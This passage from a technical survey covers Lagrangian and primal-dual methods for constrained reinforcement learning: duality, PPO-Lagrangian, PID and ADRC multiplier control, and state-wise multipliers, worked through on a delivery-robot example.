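A strictly feasible policy ensures that $d$ is not at the left end of the curve, where the curve can be vertical. Suppose an agent chooses a speed $x$ between 0 and 1, receives reward $x$, incurs cost $x^2$ and has a budget of zero. It must stand still, but for any multiplier $\lambda \geq 1/2$, the speed that maximizes the Lagrangian is $1/(2\lambda)$, which is positive. The dual function, $1/(4\lambda)$, approaches the correct value of zero as $\lambda$ grows, but no finite $\lambda$ attains it.

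A strictly feasible policy also limits how large the multiplier can be. If a policy $\pi^\dagger$ leaves an amount $C$ of the budget unspent, then $P^* = D(\lambda^*) \ge J_r(\pi^\dagger) + \lambda^* C$, so

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{P^* - J_r(\pi^\dagger)}{C}.$$

Slowing down for every crowd gives the delivery robot a reward of 0.5 and leaves 0.1 of slack in the constraint. The bound is then $(0.6-0.5)/0.1 = 1$, which equals the optimal Lagrange multiplier.

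If no policy is feasible, the multiplier has no finite optimum. In the variant where even slow driving through a crowd has a cost of 0.5, the dual function is $0.5 - 0.15\lambda$ for $\lambda$ above 2, which decreases without bound as $\lambda$ grows. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on constraints in deep learning generally, point out that a multiplier's continual growth is a useful warning that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy.

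Strong duality for finitely many states and actions is an older result that follows from the linear programme, as *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) shows in a few lines. In this setting, the duality gap is zero even without a strictly feasible policy. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), for instance, proves strong duality for long-run averages assuming only that the problem is feasible. The result depends on having a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the gap may be positive when the policy must meet its budget under the worst of several sets.

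### Policies limited to a neural network

The theorem covers all policies, but training searches only those that a given neural network can represent. Paternain and colleagues measure this difference by a number $\epsilon$, unrelated to the perturbation radius. For every policy, the network must be able to represent one whose action probabilities in each state differ from that policy's by at most $\epsilon$ in total. Small errors in the actions lead the agent into different states, but discounting limits how far the errors accumulate, so the two policies' occupancy measures differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

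Let $D_\theta^*$ be the optimal dual value when the policy must come from the network, and let $B_r$ and $B_c$ be the largest possible reward and cost in one step. With returns expressed per step (the discounted total times $1-\gamma$), the result is

$$P^* \ \ge\ D_\theta^* \ \ge\ P^* - (B_r + \lambda_\epsilon B_c)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the optimal multiplier for a budget that is tighter by $B_c\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For discounted totals, the error term needs another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which the printed theorem leaves out.

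The bound is proportional to $\epsilon$, but it can still be large. If rewards and costs are at most 1, the multiplier is 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, then even $\epsilon = 0.001$ allows an error of 0.2 per step, a third of the delivery robot's best reward. This is a worst case. In the robot's corridor, errors do not accumulate because actions do not affect later states.

A more serious difficulty is that $\epsilon$ may not be small. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that commonly used networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. If the best policy sometimes drives at full speed and otherwise at walking pace, a single bell curve cannot represent it, and a larger network with the same kind of output does not help.

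The effect appears in an experiment where an agent has to cross a river by one of two bridges. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path algorithm found the best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, the duality gap vanished. The gap grew when the policy had to treat neighbouring squares of the map as one state, and with the coarsest grouping the agent never learned to reach its goal.

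*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) proves a similar almost-zero gap for a family of risk measures that includes CVaR, again assuming a strictly feasible policy. A constraint on the worst episodes therefore does not by itself rule out using multipliers.

### The right price may not determine the policy

Strong duality concerns the problem's optimal value and does not ensure that a policy maximising the Lagrangian is feasible. If the delivery robot drives fast in a crowd with probability $p$, its reward is $0.5 + 0.5p$ and its cost is $0.5p$, so at $\lambda = 1$ the Lagrangian is 0.6 for every $p$. The best feasible policy, $p = 0.2$, maximises it, but so does $p = 1$, whose cost is five times the budget. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the only maximiser is to always drive fast, and when $\lambda$ is above 1, it is to always slow down, so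 no value of $\lambda$ makes $p = 0.2$ the only maximiser.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this problem is widespread. Every optimal policy of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, but a policy that maximises the Lagrangian need not be optimal for the constrained problem. Maximising the Lagrangian is an unconstrained problem, so some deterministic policy achieves the maximum. If only randomised policies solve the constrained problem, the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ therefore has at least two maximisers, one deterministic and one randomised, and the deterministic one is not a solution.

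In their monitoring task, each of two regions needs at least a third of the agent's time and the base should get the rest. A single reward for this task gives 1 for each step at the base and fixed amounts, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, for each step in the regions. If both amounts are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can and spends only half its time in the two regions combined, when the task requires two thirds. If either is above 1, the agent stays in the region with the higher reward and never returns to the base. If both equal 1, every step gives the same reward and every policy is optimal, including one that ignores a region entirely.

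Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that constrained learning can solve problems that no fixed weighting of rewards can. This is compatible with the zero-gap theorem, which the same four researchers proved. The weights $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ give the correct optimal value, and the correct policy is among the maximisers. But all the maximisers achieve the same weighted value, so an algorithm that learns only from the weighted reward may learn a different one.

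One way to break the tie is to pay the agent a small bonus for randomness, as in the entropy-regularised Lagrangian of *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026). With a bonus of $\tau$ per unit of entropy, the delivery robot drives fast in a crowd with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1-\lambda)/\tau}},$$

which changes smoothly with the price. For $\tau = 0.1$, a price of about 1.14 gives $p = 0.2$ and no other policy does as well. The bonus also makes the robot drive slowly in clear corridors now and then. With $\tau = 0.1$ this happens about once in 20,000 clear corridors, but with $\tau = 1$ it happens in more than a quarter of them.

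### Giving the multiplier to the policy

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' own remedy is state augmentation. They make the multiplier an input to the policy, so that one network, $\pi(a \mid s, \lambda)$, learns the best behaviour at every price. During training, the algorithm samples many multipliers and rewards the agent with $r - \lambda(c - d)$. In use, the network no longer changes but the multiplier does. After each block of steps, the agent compares its average cost $\bar{c}$ in that block with the limit and sets

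$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{c} - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size.

When the delivery robot spends a block driving fast through crowds, its cost averages 0.5 per step and the multiplier rises by $0.4\eta$. When it spends a block slowing down for them, its cost is zero and the multiplier falls by $0.1\eta$. The multiplier therefore tracks how far the robot's accumulated cost has exceeded its budget, and it stays near 1 when there are four slow blocks for each fast one. The robot then drives fast through crowds a fifth of the time and earns an average of 0.6 per step at a cost of 0.1, although it never follows the optimal policy in any block.

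The theorem behind the method assumes a strictly feasible policy, bounded rewards and costs, unbiased cost measurements and a network that maximises the Lagrangian for each value of the multiplier. Under these conditions, the long-run average cost satisfies the constraint with probability 1, and the average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $\eta$ is the step size and $B$ is the largest possible difference between one step's cost and the limit. For the delivery robot, $B = 0.9$, so a step size of 0.1 lowers the average reward by at most about 0.04.

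Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tried a larger version of the monitoring task, with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time. In 100 runs of 200,000 steps, every run met all four requirements. But the guarantee covers only the long run. If each block lasted a whole shift of 100 steps, the robot's fast shifts would cost about 50 each, five times the budget for a shift. The method also depends on accurate cost measurements while the robot is in use. If the robot fails to record the cost of a crowd, the Lagrange multiplier falls when it should rise.

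Another option is to keep the policies from all stages of training and pick one at random for each run. This reproduces the correct averages but requires storing every network, because averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour. Stopping the alternating updates at an arbitrary moment is risky because the policy may then be far over or far under the budget.

Engineers have since applied state augmentation to radio networks, for example in *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (2025). *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026) notes that the original method does not specify which multipliers to sample in training. The choice matters because the learned policy may respond poorly to multipliers that were rarely sampled.

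*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) also updates a multiplier during use, but does not train the policy on it. The agent is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and it adapts to an unfamiliar task from its record of past episodes. A separate part of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat{c}$ of each action, and the agent multiplies the action's probability by $e^{-\lambda\hat{c}}$. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero and changes after each episode. The agent had a lower average cost than the same kind of agent without a multiplier in all five test environments, and a lower final return in four. Kwon and colleagues give no guarantee that the agent meets its budget, and the prediction ignores costs that arrive later.

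### Whether a hand-tuned penalty is good enough

Since a suitable multiplier exists, a designer could try to find it by hand and leave it fixed. This can work if the trade-off between reward and cost is smooth. Suppose the crowd density $x$ in the robot's corridor is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and driving fast has a cost of $x$. With a multiplier of $\lambda \ge 1$, the robot drives fast whenever $x < 1/\lambda$, and its average cost is $1/(2\lambda^2)$. Setting $\lambda = 2.24$ brings this to 0.1 without randomising, and small errors in $\lambda$ cause only small errors in the cost. Large problems with many different situations may well behave like this.

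But the right penalty depends on how dense the crowds are. If their density instead varies evenly between 0 and 0.5, a penalty of 2.24 leads to an average cost of 0.2, twice the limit. The designer would have to search for a new penalty, but the limit would stay the same.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested fixed multipliers on eight simulated tasks, four in navigation and four in which a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. They trained PPO with 25 fixed values between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds for each, and picked the best value for each of two cost limits per task. They compared these best fixed values with two rules that adjust the multiplier automatically. Gradient updates change it in proportion to the excess cost, as in the formula above. Proportional-integral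 (PI) control also reacts directly to the latest excess. The table shows how often the average cost over ten seeds was above the limit.

| Multiplier | Over the limit, out of 16 settings | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value | 7 | 27% (506 against 400) |
| Gradient updates | 4 | 11% (27.8 against 25) |
| PI control | 7 | 175% (27.5 against 10) |

Fixed multipliers also often left much of the cost budget unused. On one running task with a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier led to a cost of 6.3 and a return of 1,292, while gradient updates led to a cost of 24.5 and a return of 1,683. On a navigation task with the same limit, however, the fixed multiplier led to a higher return than gradient updates at a quarter of the cost. No method was best on every task, and results varied widely between seeds.

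The fixed multipliers had two advantages in this comparison. Finding them took 250 training runs per task, compared with ten runs for each automatic rule at each limit. Spoor and colleagues also rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, so a "fixed" multiplier set the relative weight of the two gradients, while the penalty per unit of cost could still change during training. A constant penalty would probably be harder to tune.

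Ramirez and colleagues found a larger difference in a small classification problem, where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers as fixed penalties and as step sizes for a learned multiplier. None of the penalties came within a percentage point of the target. The closest gave an average probability of 75% with an accuracy of 74%, while the learned multiplier reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes and an accuracy of 84%. The learned multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the penalties they tried, so a finer search over penalties would probably have succeeded. They claim that a step size is easier to choose because it affects only how well the algorithm solves the problem, whereas a penalty determines which problem it solves.

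Learned multipliers need more care in reinforcement learning, where cost estimates are much noisier. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used library, warns that these algorithms are sensitive to the multiplier's initial value and learning rate. Setting either too high may reduce the reward, and setting them too low may lead the agent to violate the constraint. The multiplier can also oscillate during training.

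Ramirez and colleagues accept fixed penalties for preferences with no clear threshold, such as using less energy. For firm requirements, they object that a penalty makes the limit easy to relax without anyone noticing. Lowering the penalty on collisions looks like tuning a parameter, whereas raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.2 openly allows twice as much harm.

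## How a policy and its multiplier are trained together

Finding the best policy for a single multiplier takes a full training run, so trying many multipliers would be slow. Primal-dual training adjusts both in the same run, alternating between improving the policy a little at the current multiplier and updating the multiplier from the measured cost. In optimisation theory, the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier is the dual variable. Many papers call the multiplier's update dual ascent because they write the Lagrangian with the opposite sign, so they maximise the dual function instead of minimising it.

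### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with a second critic and a multiplier. OmniSafe's example run on a navigation task has 10 million steps in batches of 20,000, which makes 500 iterations. In each iteration:

1. The current policy acts for 20,000 steps. The program records the reward and cost of every step and takes the average total cost per episode as its estimate of $J_c$.
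2. The program uses the reward critic and the cost critic to estimate two advantages, $A_r$ and $A_c$, for each action taken, and fits both critics to the new data.
3. It combines the two into a single advantage, $A = (A_r - \lambda A_c)/(1+\lambda)$.
4. PPO's clipped update makes actions with a positive combined advantage more probable and the others less probable.
5. The multiplier moves in proportion to the excess cost: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$.

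The advantages come from the critics' prediction errors. Suppose the cost critic predicts a further cost of 4 from a state, and the next step costs 1 and leads to a state with a predicted cost of 5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first prediction was too low by $1 + 0.99 \times 5 - 4 = 1.95$. The estimate of $A_c$ is the sum of these errors over this step and all later ones, with the error $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $(0.99 \times 0.95)^k$.

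The combined advantage is a weighted average of $A_r$ and $-A_c$. At $\lambda = 1$ both count equally, and at $\lambda = 9$ the cost has 90% of the weight. If the delivery robot drives fast through crowds with probability 0.2, then driving fast has an advantage of 0.8 in both reward and cost. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the combined advantage is 0.27, so the update makes fast driving more likely. At $\lambda = 3$ it is −0.4, so the update makes fast driving less likely. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ stops a large multiplier from producing very large updates, without changing which policy is best.

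SafePO, a library from the group behind OmniSafe, has these defaults for PPO-Lagrangian:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Cost limit $d$ | 25 per episode |
| Starting multiplier | 0.001 |
| Multiplier learning rate $\eta$ | 0.035 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 |
| PPO clipping range | 0.2 |
| Learning rate of policy and critics | 0.0003 |
| Units per hidden layer | 64 (256 for two complex robots) |

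In the documentation's sample calculation, the episode cost is 50 and the limit is 25. By the formula in step 5, the multiplier would increase by $0.035 \times 25 = 0.875$. The library instead passes the excess cost to Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so the first step is about 0.035 regardless of how large the excess is. If the cost stays above the limit, the multiplier needs roughly 30 iterations to reach 1. With batches of 20,000 steps, the agent spends about 600,000 steps over the limit in that time.

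OmniSafe's text puts the multiplier update last, but its outline of the code puts it before the policy update. With the second order, a new cost measurement affects the policy one iteration sooner.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every intermediate policy within the budget. It does not carry a multiplier from one iteration to the next. Instead, it solves a small constrained problem around the current policy $\pi_k$: find the nearby policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost,

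$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\ a \sim \pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big],$$

is at most $d$. The estimate is accurate only for policies close to $\pi_k$, so a further constraint limits how far the policy may move.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the resulting guarantee as near-satisfaction of the constraint at every iteration. They add that each update requires a slow line search, and that simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well or better in Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym experiments. In a car navigation experiment in *Saute RL*, CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO, PPO's predecessor, had the same average task score and nearly the same average cost during training (16.75 and 16.65). Neither method reduced the cost by much, since the same agent without any constraint averaged 19.88.

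### Why the cost oscillates

The delivery robot example shows why primal-dual training may never settle. Suppose the agent fully re-optimises its policy after every multiplier update, so that it always drives fast through crowds when $\lambda < 1$ and always slows down when $\lambda > 1$. With $\eta = 0.5$, the multiplier rises by 0.2 after a fast policy and falls by 0.05 after a slow one. The middle columns of the table show the result when $\lambda$ starts at 0.98. The last two columns add the small bonus for randomness from the entropy-regularised Lagrangian, with $\tau = 0.1$.

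| Iteration | $\lambda$ | Cost per step | $\lambda$ with bonus | Cost per step with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 0 | 1.07 | 0.169 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.117 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 0 | 1.13 | 0.110 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.106 |

Without the bonus, the same five policies repeat forever. One of them has a cost of five times the budget, although the average cost equals the budget of 0.1 and the average reward is 0.6, the optimum. If training stops after iteration 1 or 6, the robot keeps this reckless policy; otherwise, it keeps one that never uses its budget. A smaller $\eta$ reduces the swings in the multiplier but not in the cost. A better rule for choosing $\lambda$ would not help either, because no value of $\lambda$ makes the correct policy the only best response.

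PPO changes the policy only a little in each iteration, which gives the multiplier more time to react. Let $p$ be the probability of driving fast through a crowd. If $p$ and $\lambda$ both follow their gradients, and the multiplier's learning rate is $\alpha$, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \alpha\big(\tfrac{1}{2}p - 0.1\big).$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

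$$\frac{d^2p}{dt^2} = -\frac{\alpha}{4}\,(p - 0.2).$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. If $p$ starts at 0.4 with $\lambda = 1$, the cost swings between 0 and 0.2 and never settles at 0.1. The multiplier rises as long as the cost is above the budget, so it peaks when the cost has fallen back to the budget, a quarter of a cycle after the cost itself peaks. Stooke and colleagues observed the same lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons.

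Their general equation for the motion, which builds on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, also contains a friction term. The friction depends on the curvature of the reward and cost as functions of the policy's parameters. The robot's reward and cost are linear in $p$, so its motion has no friction. Most tasks will have some friction, but not necessarily enough.

Convergence proofs usually require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so that the policy can adjust to it. Stooke and colleagues point out that training may then produce many policies that exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect.

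### Guarantees for the average and for the final policy

Many guarantees for primal-dual training concern the average over all the policies it produces. The main argument is short. The update rule implies $\lambda_{k+1} \ge \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)$, and adding this up over $K$ iterations gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big) \ \le\ \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\eta K}.$$

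If the multiplier stays bounded, the right side shrinks to zero, so the average cost meets the budget in the long run. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) prove a guarantee of this kind and a lower bound on the average reward in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The delivery robot's cycle meets the budget on average even though every fifth policy is far over it.

Many regret bounds, which apply to an agent that learns while it is in use, have the same weakness. They add up the reward the agent loses compared with the best feasible policy and, separately, its excess cost $J_c(\pi_k) - d$, so unspent budget in one episode cancels an excess in another. After 1,000 iterations of the robot's cycle, the summed excess cost is zero, but counting only the excesses, $\sum_k \max(0,\ J_c(\pi_k) - d)$, gives $200 \times 0.4 = 80$. Cancelling makes little sense if the cost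 is an injury, though it is reasonable if the cost is energy, since a saving today can offset extra use tomorrow.

In a small problem, averaging the occupancy measures gives a single usable policy. Over the robot's cycle, the average share of steps spent driving fast through a crowd is 0.1, which corresponds to the correct policy, $p = 0.2$. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, combine this averaging with a slightly tighter constraint, so that the errors left over from training don't violate the original one. If the robot's average cost could be off by 0.01 per step, training with a limit of 0.09 would keep the true cost within 0.1. The robot would then drive fast through 18% of crowds and earn 0.59 per step instead of 0.6.

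To come within $\epsilon$ of the best reward with no violation, their algorithm needs a number of samples that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier result was $1/\epsilon^5$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, this reduces the number of samples from ten billion to ten thousand. The proof requires finitely many states and actions and a simulator that can produce the next state for any state and action. It covers only the final averaged policy, so policies during training may still exceed the budget. A neural-network policy also has no table of occupancies to average.

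A last-iterate guarantee concerns the policy that training ends with. The bonus for randomness makes such guarantees possible because the agent's best response then changes smoothly with the multiplier. In the table, the cost approaches 0.1 without cycling, and near the solution each iteration reduces the multiplier's error to $1 - 0.8\eta = 0.6$ of its previous value. With $\eta$ above 2.5, the iteration would again be unstable. Ding and colleagues published last-iterate convergence results for constrained MDPs in 2023, which Spoor and colleagues describe as extending safety beyond the asymptotic case. But convergence alone does not keep the final policy within its cost limit. All six costs in the table's last column are above 0.1, so the robot would still need a tighter limit to be safe after finitely many iterations.

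### PID control of the multiplier

Engineers have a standard remedy for this kind of oscillation. A thermostat or a cruise control often uses proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which sets its output from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Stooke and colleagues noticed that the ordinary multiplier update uses only the accumulated error, and added the other two terms:

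$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,e_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\Delta_k\big).$$

The current excess cost is $e_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$. The integral $I_k = \max(0,\ I_{k-1} + e_k)$ is the running total of excess cost, and $\Delta_k = \max(0,\ J_c(\pi_k) - J_c(\pi_{k-1}))$ is the latest increase in cost. The gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ weight the three terms. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary update.

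The table shows a short example with a limit of 25 and gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01. The cost before the first iteration was also 40. The example leaves out the smoothing that real implementations apply.

| Iteration | Cost | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.95 |
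| 4 | 20 | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The integral term peaks in iteration 3, when the cost has already fallen to 30. The proportional term peaks when the cost does and turns negative as soon as the cost falls below the limit. The integral term is still necessary because only it can keep the multiplier positive once the cost equals the limit.

On the delivery robot, the proportional term supplies the missing friction. With strength $\beta$, it changes the equation of motion to

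$$\frac{d^2p}{dt^2} = -\frac{\beta}{4}\,\frac{dp}{dt} - \frac{\alpha}{4}\,(p - 0.2).$$

The oscillation now dies out, and at $\beta = 4\sqrt{\alpha}$ the robot settles as fast as it can without overshooting. A derivative term alone would make the swings slower but no smaller, like extra weight on the spring. But Stooke and colleagues' general analysis shows that the derivative term can help where the cost is curved, by anticipating a coming violation. They also warn that it may cause instability.

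Experimental results differ on how much PID control helps. Stooke and colleagues reported the best Safety Gym results up to that time, with much smaller cost oscillations. In *Saute RL*, PID control made no significant difference even after considerable tuning. On the car navigation task, it lowered the average cost from 16.7 to 13.7, but the cost exceeded by the worst 1% of episodes rose from 64 to 83.

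Spoor and colleagues tested only one PI configuration, with $K_P = K_I = 0.0001$ and no derivative term, so their finding that PI control exceeded the limit in 7 of 16 settings is weak evidence of the method's potential. When the gains are equal, the proportional term is no larger than the amount one iteration adds to the integral, so the controller behaves almost like the ordinary update. In the example above, $K_P$ was ten times $K_I$.

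### A moving target for the cost

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) is a more recent technique from control engineering. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply it to the multiplier in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. They model the cost during training as a quantity that the multiplier pushes down and an unknown disturbance $f$ also affects. $f$ covers everything the model leaves out, including the policy's search for reward and the noise in the cost measurements. A small running calculation, called an "observer", estimates $f$ from recent costs so that the multiplier can cancel it.

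The second ingredient is a target $r(t)$ that starts at the current cost and falls gradually to the budget. If the cost starts at $J_0$ and is not changing, the target is

$$r(t) = d + (J_0 - d)(1 + c\,t)\,e^{-ct},$$

where $c$ sets the speed. With $c = 0.1$, a starting cost of 60 and a budget of 25, the target is about 51 after ten time steps, 39 after 20 and 26 after 50. This avoids a sudden large penalty at the start, but it also means that the controller accepts costs above the budget early in training.

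Substituting the observer's estimate into the control rule gives the multiplier as a function of the tracking error $e = J_c - r$:

$$\lambda = (k_p + \omega k_d)\,e + \omega k_p \int e\,dt + (k_d + \omega)\,\frac{de}{dt} - \frac{d^2r}{dt^2},$$

with the result set to zero if it is negative. This is a PID controller that aims at a moving target, and with a constant target it is exactly a PID controller. The observer therefore does not add a new kind of term. What it adds is a way to set the three gains together through $\omega$, which the algorithm keeps above a lower bound that it estimates from how sharply recent costs have changed. (The printed pseudocode has $k_p$ where this formula has $k_d$ in the derivative gain, which matters to anyone who implements it.)

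The table shows how often the cost exceeded the limit of 25 during training, averaged over random seeds. The algorithms DDPG and TD3 learn from stored past experience as well as new data.

| Algorithm and task | Ordinary update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, car pushing a box | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, racing car reaching goals | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, car pushing a box | 55% | 45% | 29% |
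| TRPO, racing car reaching goals | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG, car pushing a box | 66% | 52% | 47% |
| DDPG, racing car reaching goals | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3, car pushing a box | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3, racing car reaching goals | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC has the lowest rate in every row, but the agents still exceed the limit for much of their training. With PPO on the racing-car task, the average cost was 30 under ADRC and 49 under PID, and results varied by around 20 percentage points between seeds.

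Zhang and colleagues report reductions of up to 74% in how often violations occur, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost. These figures match the comparison with PID at a single setting in a test of different gains, PPO on the racing-car task with $k_p = 0.01$. Violations were 58% less frequent than with PID at the default $k_p = 0.1$, and only 12% less frequent at $k_p = 1$, so the controller still needs tuning. Removing the moving target raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, and removing the automatic choice of $\omega$ raised it to 54%. The PID baseline had a violation rate of 79%, but its gains were also weaker. At $\omega = 1$, for instance, ADRC's default integral gain would be ten times PID's, and its derivative gain about a hundred times PID's. A PID controller with equally strong gains might reduce the difference.

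Their theory bounds the long-run average of $\max(0,\ J_c - d)$, in which spare budget at one time cannot offset an excess at another. The bound shrinks as $\omega$ grows. It applies to the simplified model of cost and disturbance, and they do not claim that it makes individual episodes safe.

### Learning rates that depend on the multiplier

The right learning rate for the policy also depends on the multiplier. The gradient of $J_r - \lambda J_c$ becomes larger and more sensitive as $\lambda$ grows, so an update that is the right size at a low multiplier can overshoot at a high one. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues showed this with PPO on a car that must drive fast without breaking its constraint. At a fixed multiplier of 1, a policy learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003, and at a multiplier of 5 the reverse was true.

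They derive two learning rates from a bound on the error in each policy update. If $L_r$ and $L_c$ measure how quickly the gradients of reward and cost can change, the Lagrangian's gradient can change at a rate of $L(\lambda) = L_r + \lambda L_c$. One learning rate is proportional to $1/L(\lambda)$ and the other to $1/L(\lambda)^2$. Nobody knows these constants for a neural network, so the practical versions are

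$$\frac{0.001}{\lambda + 3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.015}{(\lambda + 6)^2}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ they give 0.00025 and 0.00031, and at $\lambda = 5$ both give about 0.00012. Dividing the combined advantage by $1+\lambda$ has a similar purpose, but PPO implementations commonly use Adam for the policy as well, and Adam largely cancels changes in the gradient's scale. A lower learning rate still shortens the step.

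To test how much tuning the new rates need, they multiplied a constant learning rate and the numerators of the two formulas by each of eight factors from 0.2 to 4. The table gives the averages over these factors, with five runs per factor, and the number of factors for which the average cost was below the limit of 10.

| Learning rate | Return | Spread of returns across factors | Cost | Within the limit |
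|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 514 | 41 | 9.0 | 5 of 8 |
| Proportional to $1/(\lambda+3)$ | 529 | 16 | 11.0 | 4 of 8 |
| Proportional to $1/(\lambda+6)^2$ | 531 | 15 | 9.9 | 5 of 8 |

The adaptive rates raised the return and made it less dependent on tuning, but the policies were no more likely to meet the constraint. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the Lagrangian is strongly convex in the policy's parameters, which is generally false in reinforcement learning.

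### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier gives cost the same weight in every state. This works for a limit on the expected total cost, but a designer may instead require that the expected future cost stay low from every starting state. Each state then has its own constraint and needs its own multiplier. A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so the usual approach is to train a neural network $\lambda_w(s)$ that outputs a multiplier for any state.

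The ordinary update works poorly for such a network. Raising the multiplier at a dangerous state also raises it at safe states nearby, because they share the network's parameters. When the policy later visits other states, training on them can erase a penalty that is still needed. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called ALaM, which makes two changes.

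The first change is a quadratic penalty on violations, which turns the Lagrangian into an "augmented" Lagrangian. The delivery robot shows its effect with a single multiplier. Writing $g = 0.5p - 0.1$ for its excess cost, the robot's reward is $0.6 + g$. If the total $\lambda + \rho g$ is positive, the robot maximises

$$0.6 + g - \lambda g - \frac{\rho}{2}\,g^2,$$

and the best choice is $g = (1-\lambda)/\rho$, as long as this corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the robot now has a single best policy, $p = 0.2$. The multiplier's update is $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \rho g$, which equals 1 after one step. For example, with $\rho = 5$ and a starting multiplier of 0.5, the robot first has a cost of 0.2 per step and then exactly 0.1.

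The penalty works much like the proportional term in PID control, because it makes the effective weight on cost $\lambda + \rho g$, which changes immediately with the current excess. But the agent takes the penalty into account while it optimises, whereas PID control holds the multiplier fixed during each policy update, so an agent that fully optimised under PID control would still jump between 0 and 0.5.

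The second change replaces gradient updates of the multiplier network with regression. For each state in a batch, the algorithm calculates the value that the multiplier should have next,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_w(s) + \rho F(s)\big),$$

where $F(s)$ is the expected future cost from $s$. It then trains the network to fit these targets. The batch includes safe states with their own targets, which counteracts the spread of penalties from dangerous ones.

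The experiments combine ALaM with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards randomness and reuses past experience. The multiplier network gets five small updates after every 200 policy updates, and its learning rate is a tenth of the policy's. The penalty strength $\rho$ grows by 1% whenever violations are too large, up to a maximum of 5. The theory requires an expected cost of zero, but the experiments allow up to 0.1.

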